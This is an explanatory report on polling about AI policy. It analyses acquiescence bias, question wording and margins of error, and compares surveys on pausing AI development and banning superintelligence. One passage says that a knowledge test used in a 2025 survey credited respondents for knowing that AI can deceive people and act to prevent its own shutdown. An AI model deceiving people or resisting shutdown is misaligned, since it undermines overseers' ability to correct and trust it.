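# Which AI policies the public supports: what the polls show and how far to trust them

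## How polls measure support for AI policies

Surveys about AI policy ask the public what governments should do about artificial intelligence, such as whether to require safety tests or stop companies from building certain systems. Few pollsters asked about this before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2023 they have asked often, mostly in the United States, and legislators, companies and campaigners cite the results as evidence of what voters want. Some of the disagreement between polls reflects real uncertainty among the public, and a good part of it comes from differences in the questions, the answer options and how pollsters find respondents.

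News coverage often conflates two kinds of poll question, abstract risk items and concrete asks. An abstract risk item asks about danger or worry in general and proposes no policy. For example, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine *The Argument* thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. That figure does not imply any particular policy, and only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A concrete ask proposes a policy specific enough that one could tell whether a government had adopted it. For example, in *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked about a bill that would make companies test their most powerful AI systems for safety before releasing them.

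### Question formats and their biases

Pollsters often ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. Some people tend to agree whatever the statement says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The Pew Research Center reports in *Writing Survey Questions* that less educated and less informed respondents do this more than others, and recommends offering a choice between two opposing statements instead.

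Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this bias with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, they randomly assigned respondents to see either the usual wording or its negation. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the statement that he had not. Without acquiescence bias, both versions should give the same rate of belief. On most questions they did not, and in the worst cases the usual wording overstated belief by 40 points or more. One explanation, which Hill and Roberts take from the older literature, is that people tend to agree when they do not know how to answer, as often happens with questions about AI policy.

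Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 American adults about a long list of statements for *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. Two were near opposites: "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support" (full wording in Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Among people who gave an opinion, 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. These figures add up to 108%, so at least roughly one in twelve agreed with both.

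Hill and Roberts propose a correction that also works here, which is to average the results from the two versions. This cancels the pull toward agreement if it is equally strong in both. Support is 71% on the first statement and 63% on the second (counting everyone with an opinion who did not agree with it), so the average is 67%. Acquiescence therefore added about four points to the headline figure but did not create the majority. This correction isn't possible when a poll has no reversed version of the statement.

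Agree-disagree items also tend to be double-barreled, meaning that they cover two things but allow only one answer. The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire includes the statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A person who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to look into it has no good answer, and a high score doesn't show whether people endorsed the warning or the demand for action.

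A support-or-oppose question presents one proposal without an alternative. Someone who could live with a ban on new AI systems but would much rather have safety tests will count as a supporter of both, so the two percentages don't help a legislator choose between them. The question can also leave out a proposal's drawbacks. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but support was 43% when the question added that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Pollsters on AI often try to deal with this by putting an argument from supporters and one from critics above the question, but the weaker argument limits how well this works.

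In a forced-choice question, respondents pick between two stated policies, usually with "not sure" allowed. This largely removes acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. But the pollster writes both options, and a weak alternative makes any proposal look better. Labels matter too. In January 2002, when Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, 34% chose foreign policy, but when "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 52% chose that. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of the use of surveys in AI research and governance, lists the suggestion that people must trade benefits against risks as a framing effect. A question that sets innovation against safety implies that a country cannot have both.

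Questions with three or more options let people choose a middle position, but they also steer people toward the listed answers. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters who saw a list of issues picked the economy as the one that had mattered most, while 35% named it when Pew asked without a list. People filling in a questionnaire themselves favor options near the top, and people listening on the telephone favor the ones they heard last, so careful pollsters shuffle the order. Offering two restrictive options and one permissive option splits the people who favor restrictions, which makes the permissive option look more popular than it is unless the reader adds the shares for the two restrictive options.

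The conjoint experiment is the most elaborate of these designs. Researchers build policy packages out of a few features, vary the features at random and ask people to choose between two packages at a time. The random variation lets researchers measure each feature's separate effect on people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. Each package had a goal (innovation or safety), an authority (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international). People chose packages aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than packages aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features.

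Those 12 points are a difference between packages, though a news report could easily misstate them as the share of people who prefer safety. Lundgren and Tallberg used only three features so that respondents could manage the comparison, which also makes their packages far simpler than any bill. "Safety" in the abstract is hard to dislike, but the design makes people weigh one good thing against another. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that most earlier studies asked about general attitudes to AI rather than concrete choices.

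Every format can also record opinions that people make up on the spot. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives results for 1,241 people who answered the same questions twice, roughly four months apart. The correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position and 0 no relation, was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for views on new data centers nearby. These views seem unstable, but the correlation was only 0.66 even for how often people used AI, which is a question about their own behavior. Some of the movement is therefore either real change or ordinary survey noise.

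A good number of people seem to want action on AI without having a view on who should take it. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure which level of government should take the lead. Some of the gap may exist because the pollsters offered "not sure" more visibly for one question than the other.

### Panels and the margin of error

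A probability panel consists of people whom the pollster recruited by random selection from the population. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a survey by the polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. NORC drew members at random from its AmeriSpeak panel, paid them a little for their time and interviewed some of them by telephone. The panel's recruitment rate was 24.9% of households, and 29.7% of the members invited to this survey completed it. Multiplied together, the two rates give 7.4%. Because many of the people selected at random don't take part, the pollster must still weight the answers, counting some people more heavily and others less, until the sample resembles the country.

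An opt-in panel consists of people who chose to sign up. It is cheap, and an organization can question a thousand voters in two days. Pollsters rely almost entirely on weighting to make these samples representative, and weighting can correct only for the traits they measure, such as age, education and past vote. If people who take surveys for small rewards feel differently about technology than otherwise similar people do, weighting won't correct for that difference.

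The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray from the true figure because the pollster spoke to a sample and not to everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share giving an answer. Pollsters set *p* at one half, which yields the largest margin. The AI Policy Institute, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters, and for that number the formula gives ±3.1 percentage points. The institute reports ±4.2. The difference fits the cost of weighting: when some people count double and others hardly count, the result rests in effect on fewer people. Running the formula backward from ±4.2 gives an *n* of about 540, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size. For one party's voters, roughly a third of the total, the same reasoning gives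 a margin of about ±7.

Probability panels also have wider margins of error than the bare formula gives. Annenberg reports ±3.5 points for its 1,320 respondents in the summer of 2026, where the formula would give ±2.7. Some pollsters make no visible correction. Napolitan News Service (2026) printed ±3.1 for an AI poll of 1,000 registered voters, which is exactly the uncorrected figure. By contrast, *AI Principles* (2026), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gives ±4.7 for 1,004 likely voters. The differences between these margins therefore partly reflect how candid the pollsters are about error. The formula also assumes a random draw, which opt-in panels don't use, so it is safer to read their margins as a minimum.

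A poll's margin of error does not include the effects of question wording or order. Fox News, in *voters see Big Tech as greater threat to US* (2026), reports its sampling error and notes that wording and order can also influence results. One clause changed the result of the Iraq question by 25 points, several times any margin of error in this section. Question order can also change results. In December 2008, 88% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the way things were going if they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78% if they had not. Many AI polls are long questionnaires only about AI, and a question about rules that follows ten questions about bioweapons and cyberattacks may get different answers than it would if asked on its own. A split-ballot experiment can test for wording and order effects by giving random halves of the sample different versions, so that any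 difference beyond chance must come from the change in version.

### Who asks, and what they ask about

Pew, Gallup, AP-NORC and several universities poll on AI without campaigning for a policy. Advocacy groups and industry also pay for polls. The questionnaire deserves a closer look in a commissioned poll, meaning one whose sponsor has a stake in the result. That stake is often obvious. The AI Policy Institute released a January 2026 poll of contested House districts, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), together with a statement from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network calling for AI legislation "now". Business groups commissioned their own polls in 2024, when California was debating an AI safety bill. A sponsor can get a useful number without falsifying anything, because it decides which proposals to test, how to word them, and which results to put in the headline.

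The name of the polling firm is a poor guide to whether a poll's sponsor has a stake in the results. YouGov runs polls for news organizations, including the May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults reported by CBS News (2026), but it also works for advocates. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute hired YouGov to repeat a set of the institute's own questions word for word, and the institute reports that the answers were close to the original ones. This offers some reassurance about the institute's respondents but none about its questions, since they were the same both times.

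Disinterested pollsters mostly do not ask about the proposals that advocates poll on. Pew says it takes no policy positions, and its AI surveys mainly cover use, mood and confidence. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. From the same survey, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reported that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) includes questions on whether people trust the government to regulate AI and companies to develop it responsibly, but none on a particular bill. Gallup, in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), likewise asked about harm, jobs and trust in business, and 39% said that AI does more harm than good.

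One exception is a summer 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which asked 1,202 adults about five proposals then before Congress and presented the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties found that argument worth considering and still favored all five proposals. Such surveys are rare, and much of the evidence on specific AI policies comes from organizations that want those policies to pass or fail.

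### The baseline in 2026

The public's general attitude toward AI, at least, is well established. The probability-based surveys below agree closely, even though different organizations ran them over seven months.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 17–23 | 5,119 | Speed of AI's advance | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
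| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Speed of AI's development in the U.S. | Too quickly 64%, about right 25%, too slowly 8% |
| Annenberg | February 17–March 20 | 1,330 | Government action to regulate AI | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Government action to regulate AI | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |

The rise in Annenberg's figure from 65% to 68% could be due to chance. Majorities in both parties are on the cautious side. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans took that side in AP-NORC's poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans think government has done too little.

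None of these questions is about a specific rule, so a person who answers "too little" may want anything from a label on AI-generated pictures to a worldwide ban on advanced systems. People can also want more regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the U.S. government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. These answers make it likely that many proposals to restrain AI will poll well, but they don't show which ones will, by how much, or against what alternatives.

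### Two meanings of "specific"

Some campaigners believe that specific, easily understood proposals win more support than general warnings about AI. Comparing support for a concrete proposal with agreement that AI poses some abstract risk is a poor way to test this, because the 27% who think extinction is likely and the majorities who favor various safety rules are answering different kinds of question. People can think a disaster is unlikely and still want precautions, just as they insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The two percentages would therefore differ even if being specific did not increase support. A fairer test compares proposals that differ in how specific they are, using the same question format and preferably random halves of one sample.

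"Specific" also has two senses here. A proposal may be a precise rule, such as a requirement that developers obtain a federal license before any training run above a stated amount of computing power. An official could enforce that rule, but most respondents would not know what it meant. Or a proposal may be a simple demand that is easy to picture, like this statement in the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The institute notes that the item did not specify a mechanism, and without one it would be hard to tell whether a government had complied. A ban on building a data center in one's own town is an unusually good example of a specific proposal because it is both precise and easy to picture. If support rises with precision, a campaign gains by spelling out the details of its bill. If support depends on how easily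 people can picture a proposal, those details may reduce it, and high support for the simple demand is weak evidence of support for the law needed to carry it out.

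## Pausing AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatures by March 29. The proposal was short and easy to picture, and pollsters have asked about versions of it ever since. Some versions include a critic's reply, and later ones offer a milder policy alongside the pause, so comparing the polls shows fairly well which wording changes affect the results. A pause here means a temporary halt to developing AI systems, not to building data centers, which is a separate proposal with its own polls.

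### YouGov's question and its variants

On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking researchers worldwide to stop developing certain large AI systems for at least six months. YouGov added that the signers feared "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether people would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported the pause, including 41% who supported it strongly, while 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

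This question gave the number of signers and their reasons, but no opposing views. After readers criticized the poll, YouGov ran a second one on April 7–11 with 1,000 adult citizens. It included a split-ballot experiment, in which each person saw one of three wordings chosen at random.

| What people read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal alone | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its signers' fears, then the proposal (the original wording) | 61% | 19% |
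| The letter, the fears and a reply from critics, then the proposal | 60% | 20% |

In the third version, critics said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried. But only about 333 people saw each version, so a gap between two of them would have to exceed roughly seven points to be distinguishable from chance. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one.

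Support differed more between the two polls than among the three wordings. The original question drew 69% support on April 3 and 61% about a week later, a drop too large for chance alone to explain. YouGov notes that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release. The second poll also left out non-citizens, and it asked about human extinction before it asked about the pause, which would probably raise support if it had any effect. Whatever the cause, support that can shift by eight points in a week on the same question does not reflect a settled view.

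Frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as others to support the pause. They were also more likely to oppose it, because far fewer of them were unsure.

### A question with less pressure to agree

Later that month the research organization Rethink Priorities ran its own version of the question. It wanted to reduce demand effects, which arise when a question hints at the answer the pollster wants and some respondents oblige. Rethink wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, while YouGov had cited more than 1,000. It also added a short opposing view, attributed to "other technology leaders", and a neutral answer option, which YouGov had not offered.

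Rethink used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept the answers of 2,444 adults who passed the attention checks. It then used a statistical model to estimate what the whole adult population would have answered, given its mix of age, sex, race, income, education and party. It estimated that 51% were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

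Support was nine points lower and opposition five points higher in Rethink's poll than with YouGov's balanced wording. Rethink suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the difference. Offering a neutral answer can't be the whole explanation, since it gives nobody a reason to oppose a pause. The description of the two sides may matter more. YouGov's balanced version contrasted a thousand technology leaders with unnamed critics, while Rethink's question put technology leaders on both sides, so respondents could not simply side with the experts. This is a guess, because Rethink changed several things at once and used a different panel.

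If the guess is right, roughly one in ten Americans supported the pause in YouGov's polls because of who seemed to be behind it. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one without that influence, and they did so in every demographic group Rethink examined. Opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause.

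Rethink found no clear party difference on the pause, although Democrats were more likely than others to support a federal agency to regulate AI. One of its explanations is that some people may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. YouGov's wording allowed that reading. It specified how long the pause would last but not who would enforce it, and "some kinds of AI development" could cover almost anything.

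Another 2023 question did specify enforcement. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a roundup of that year's surveys, lists a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. That level of support is close to Rethink's result and around ten points below YouGov's own. The question also covered advanced research rather than some AI development, so it is a weak test of how mentioning the law affects support. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that support for a pause rises when the pollster explains how it would work.

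Rethink called its findings preliminary and warned that, on a subject this new to most people, a survey may collect "pseudo-opinions". How strongly people hold their views may help identify such opinions. AI Impacts lists another YouGov poll from 2023, in which 56% supported a six-month pause and 20% opposed it. Only 30% supported it strongly, compared with 41% in the April 3 poll.

### Reversing the argument and reversing the proposal

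Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute repeated YouGov's original question in its AIMS survey of American adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.1% support, almost exactly YouGov's first figure. Support was 65.9% on a reversed version of the question, which presented the pause from its critics' point of view.

The three-point gap measures the effect of a one-sided argument, which was small. It doesn't measure acquiescence, because the reversal changed only the argument that came with the question. Both versions still asked about support for a pause, so someone prone to acquiescence would have said yes both times. A test for acquiescence needs a version in which a yes means the opposite, like the same survey's paired statements on regulation, where the bias added about four points. If the pause question had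 a similar bias, correcting for it would leave most of the majority in place.

In the same survey, 48.9% of respondents said AI development was moving too fast, 30.0% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 18.6% were not sure. Since 69.1% supported the pause, at least a fifth of the sample did so without calling the pace too fast. These answers can be consistent, since six months may seem a small precaution even to someone who has no complaint about speed. But the answer options also differed. Someone broadly content with the pace could choose "It's fine", but the pause question had no such option, so anyone who didn't support the pause had to oppose something that sounded prudent or say they were unsure.

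### From six months to an open-ended pause

Later polls mostly dropped the six-month limit and asked about a pause lasting until some condition was met. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4, 2025. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and described a temporary halt to developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, pending stronger regulations. Support was 67%, opposition was 16%, and 17% were not sure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until safety is proven. In September 2026, according to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence.

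An open-ended pause is a much larger demand than a six-month one, because the condition might take years to meet or never be met. Yet support was no lower than in April 2023. This may be partly because the public became more worried. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 64% thought in September 2026 that AI was developing too quickly, compared with 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey, although the two polls used different questions and different kinds of panel.

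The newer wordings also make a pause easier to accept. Few people like the idea of building dangerous machines before the rules are ready, so a halt "until" they are ready sounds reasonable. Verasight asked about systems that outperform humans at most tasks. Many respondents in 2025 may have thought such systems were still in the future, so a pause would not have taken away anything they were using. A third possibility is that people respond to the general idea of holding AI back and pay little attention to the terms. Testing this would require a split-ballot experiment that varied only the length of the pause.

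### "Slow down" as an alternative to "stop"

By September 2026, slowing AI development had become a political issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies building frontier models, the most capable AI models, were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump was resisting. That month, two pollsters that do not campaign on AI policy asked the public how far it wanted a slowdown to go.

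Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people which of four views on what AI companies in the United States should do came closest to their own. The strictest, to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", drew 30%, and slowing down drew 47%. The other two options and the people who gave no opinion made up the remaining 23%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, similarly concluded from its own poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

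So a yes-or-no question finds that 60% or more support a pause, while a list of options finds half that share for stopping. These results are compatible, because a support-or-oppose item counts everyone who would rather have a pause than nothing, while a list counts only those who like stopping best. Suppose that everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% would support a pause if it were the only proposal, that a fraction *f* of the 47% who prefer slowing down would accept it too, and that nobody else would. Then

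support for a pause = 30% + *f* × 47%

For support to reach 60%, *f* must be about 0.64, meaning that roughly two in three of the people who would rather slow down would accept a pause when the question has no milder option. Verasight's 67% would require nearly four in five. Combining polls from different years in this way doesn't prove what those people think, but it shows that both results can be true of the same public.

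The wording also accounts for some of the gap. YouGov asked about a six-month *pause* on *some kinds* of development, while Quinnipiac's option was to *stop* developing powerful systems for as long as an evaluation might take. Someone whose ideal policy is a six-month pause could reasonably have picked "slow down" from Quinnipiac's list, so the 30% is a poor estimate of how many people like a short pause best. Quinnipiac also asked what companies should do, so its figures do not measure support for a law requiring them to do it.

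For a legislator, the yes-or-no figure suggests that most voters would tolerate a pause if the alternative were doing nothing, but the list suggests that a pause would have trouble beating a credible plan to slow down. If everyone outside the 30% preferred slowing to stopping, slowing would win a direct vote by 70 to 30. Campaigners can fairly claim that 77% chose one of the two restrictive options, as long as they don't present that as support for stopping.

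Even the 77% depends on which answers the question offered. In the same month, AP-NORC found that 64% called the pace too quick when "about right" was an option. Quinnipiac's release also presents its results on threats to human survival and the need for guardrails before those on pace. If respondents answered in that order, the earlier questions may have made caution seem more natural.

Two 2023 polls listed by AI Impacts show how much support for slowing AI down can depend on whether people are also offered the option of keeping the current pace. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between slowing AI down and developing it more quickly, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose speeding up. When the polling firm Public First included the option of continuing at around the same pace, 39% chose it, 33% chose slowing down and 11% chose accelerating. The samples and wording differed,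 and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, but the 39-point gap in support for slowing down is hard to explain without the missing middle option. Many people who choose "slow down" over "speed up" seem to oppose a faster pace more than they want a slower one.

Agree-disagree questions also lack this kind of middle option. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of respondents agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Some of them might have chosen the current pace if Ipsos had offered that option.

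### Competition with China and economic cost

Trump argues that a slowdown would give China an advantage. The public does not seem to give competing with China special weight. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them important, so a question that asks people to choose between caution and competition is a better test.

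*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025. The pollsters selected 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them by telephone. Respondents chose between developing AI carefully to manage risks to the United States and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in all the groups Fox reports chose the careful approach. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely to choose it than men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over.

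Other pollsters asked people to choose between caution and speed without mentioning China. Gallup did so in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports the 2025 Axios Harris poll about what businesses should do. The AI Policy Institute presented brief arguments for each side before asking its 2023 question, which AI Impacts lists.

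| Reported by | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | Develop carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| The Daily Beast | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, even with mistakes | 77% | 23% |
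| AI Impacts | Go slowly and deliberately | Speed up development | 82% | 8% |

Fox's result doesn't stand out from the others, as it should if mentioning China strongly reduced support for caution. This comparison is between different polls, so it could miss an effect of several points. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports that in another AI Policy Institute poll, which did mention China, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to a race. The cautious option in that poll also involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could have chosen either option for national security reasons.

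All of these questions are about something much weaker than a pause. "Careful" and "get it right" describe how to develop AI, and hardly anyone would choose carelessness. Respondents can also choose these answers without supporting government action. In the Fox poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, and about one in ten wanted no regulation at all. If 80% of those voters also favored care, at least about one in six wanted care without any government role.

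The evidence on economic cost is more direct, because two surveys asked about the same pause with and without the critics' case. In YouGov's experiment, support was one point lower when the question included critics' warnings of lost economic and social benefits. In the AIMS survey, presenting the pause from the critics' point of view lowered support by three points. Neither survey named a specific economic harm, such as lost jobs or slower growth, which could have a larger effect. Most adults in AP-NORC's poll called growing the economy highly important, so they might take such a cost seriously.

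A comparable test for China would be to ask people about a pause that stops American companies while Chinese ones carry on. But YouGov's original question described the letter's proposal as "world-wide", so some supporters may have assumed that China would pause too.

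## Banning superintelligence

Unlike a pause, a ban on superintelligence could be permanent. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. Under most definitions, a ban would not affect the chatbots people already use, so they can support one without giving those up. Respondents are also judging a technology they have never seen, so their answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes it and on whether the ban would lift once the technology was safe.

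### Early polls in the United States and Britain

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 62.9% of respondents supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 64.4% supported banning data centers large enough to train it. Three years later, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

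The data center ban would be easier to enforce, because finding a large building is easier than establishing that a system is smarter than humans. Support for the two bans differed by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that naming a means of enforcement doesn't change support. Both items asked people whether they agreed with a statement, so acquiescence probably raised both figures somewhat.

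In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI commissioned YouGov polls on the subject in 2023 and January 2025. *Time* magazine reported that 60% of British adults in the second poll favored a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, while 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. At least 27% would back the safety law but did not favor the ban.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

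Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of a much more detailed American survey, which the Future of Life Institute paid for. The communications firm questioned 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. The survey's stated margin of error, ±2.2 points, does not account for weighting.

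Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI meant systems that work toward complicated goals on their own and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work, such as diagnosing illnesses or carrying out a whole research project. Superhuman AI meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, such as inventing new technologies, outmaneuvering human organizations and designing even better AI.

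The descriptions also named companies working on these systems and mentioned a controversy between proponents and critics. Respondents read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks. They then rated possible benefits and risks. For superhuman AI, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. If respondents answered the questions in the order Bryson Gillette presents them, they considered extinction and loss of control before the policy questions, which may have made them more cautious than they would be in a shorter poll.

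Bryson Gillette asked about policy in two ways. In one set of questions, people rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported regulating it like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. An immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64% support. Only 12% opposed strong regulation.

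Bryson Gillette also asked for people's overall position on how companies should develop each kind of AI.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Positions that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

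Few people support the status quo, though the exact share depends on how it is defined. The Future of Life Institute defines it as fast, unregulated development and puts support at only 5%, the share who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". But "normal business processes" also seems a fair description of how companies develop AI now, and including the people who chose it brings the total to 16% or 17%. Bryson Gillette's executive summary puts this combined share at just under one in ten, which Bryson Gillette's own tables contradict.

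### Majorities for two different policies

The 73% who supported regulated development and the 64% who supported a pause add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. They could do so because they rated each approach separately. The two policies are also compatible. Someone might want companies to stop now and resume later under strict rules, or see a pause as something a strict regulator could order.

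Some overlaps are harder to explain. Among respondents who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development. More than half supported each, so some must have supported both. Perhaps they had different systems in mind, or they approved of anything that sounded reasonable. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose in June 2026, they preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

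Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. It tested respondents on what AI systems can already do. Among high scorers, 72% thought that nobody should ever build superhuman AI or that nobody should build it before confirming its safety, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who had followed news about the dangers would therefore have scored higher, so some of this relationship comes from the choice of test questions. Other measures of familiarity were associated with less caution. The people most willing to let development continue were disproportionately daily users of AI, tech workers and people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

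### A ban or a condition

Two different results in the 2025 survey are both 64%. One is the share of people who support an immediate pause. The other is the share who would either never allow superhuman AI or allow it once it was safe. Campaigners can easily present this second figure as support for a ban, but Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two groups separately, and slightly more people would allow it once it was safe than would never allow it.

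The Future of Life Institute released the survey alongside a public statement that also set conditions. The signers, who included five Nobel laureates and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. This would be a real ban while it lasted, and the conditions might never be met, but someone could support it without thinking that superintelligence should never exist.

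The institute tested almost the same proposal on 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. In *AI Principles*, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until these conditions hold, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. The statement did not define superintelligence, and it followed six questions that set arguments for restraining AI against arguments for lighter rules. It also combined two conditions in one agree-disagree question, so actual support is probably below 69%.

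Respondents were less enthusiastic about this ban than about the other proposals for keeping humans in charge of AI. 45% strongly agreed with it, compared with 55% for independent review before companies develop highly autonomous systems and 69% for a way to shut powerful systems down quickly. The ban also had the largest share of unsure respondents. A shutdown mechanism is easy to picture and takes nothing away from anyone, but to judge the ban, respondents needed an opinion about a technology that the pollster had not explained.

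These results suggest that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building superintelligence now and about three in ten oppose ever building it. The share choosing "never" is 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, while the share choosing either "never" or "only once safe" is seven points higher. Greater capability seems to harden opposition among people who are already cautious more than it creates new opponents.

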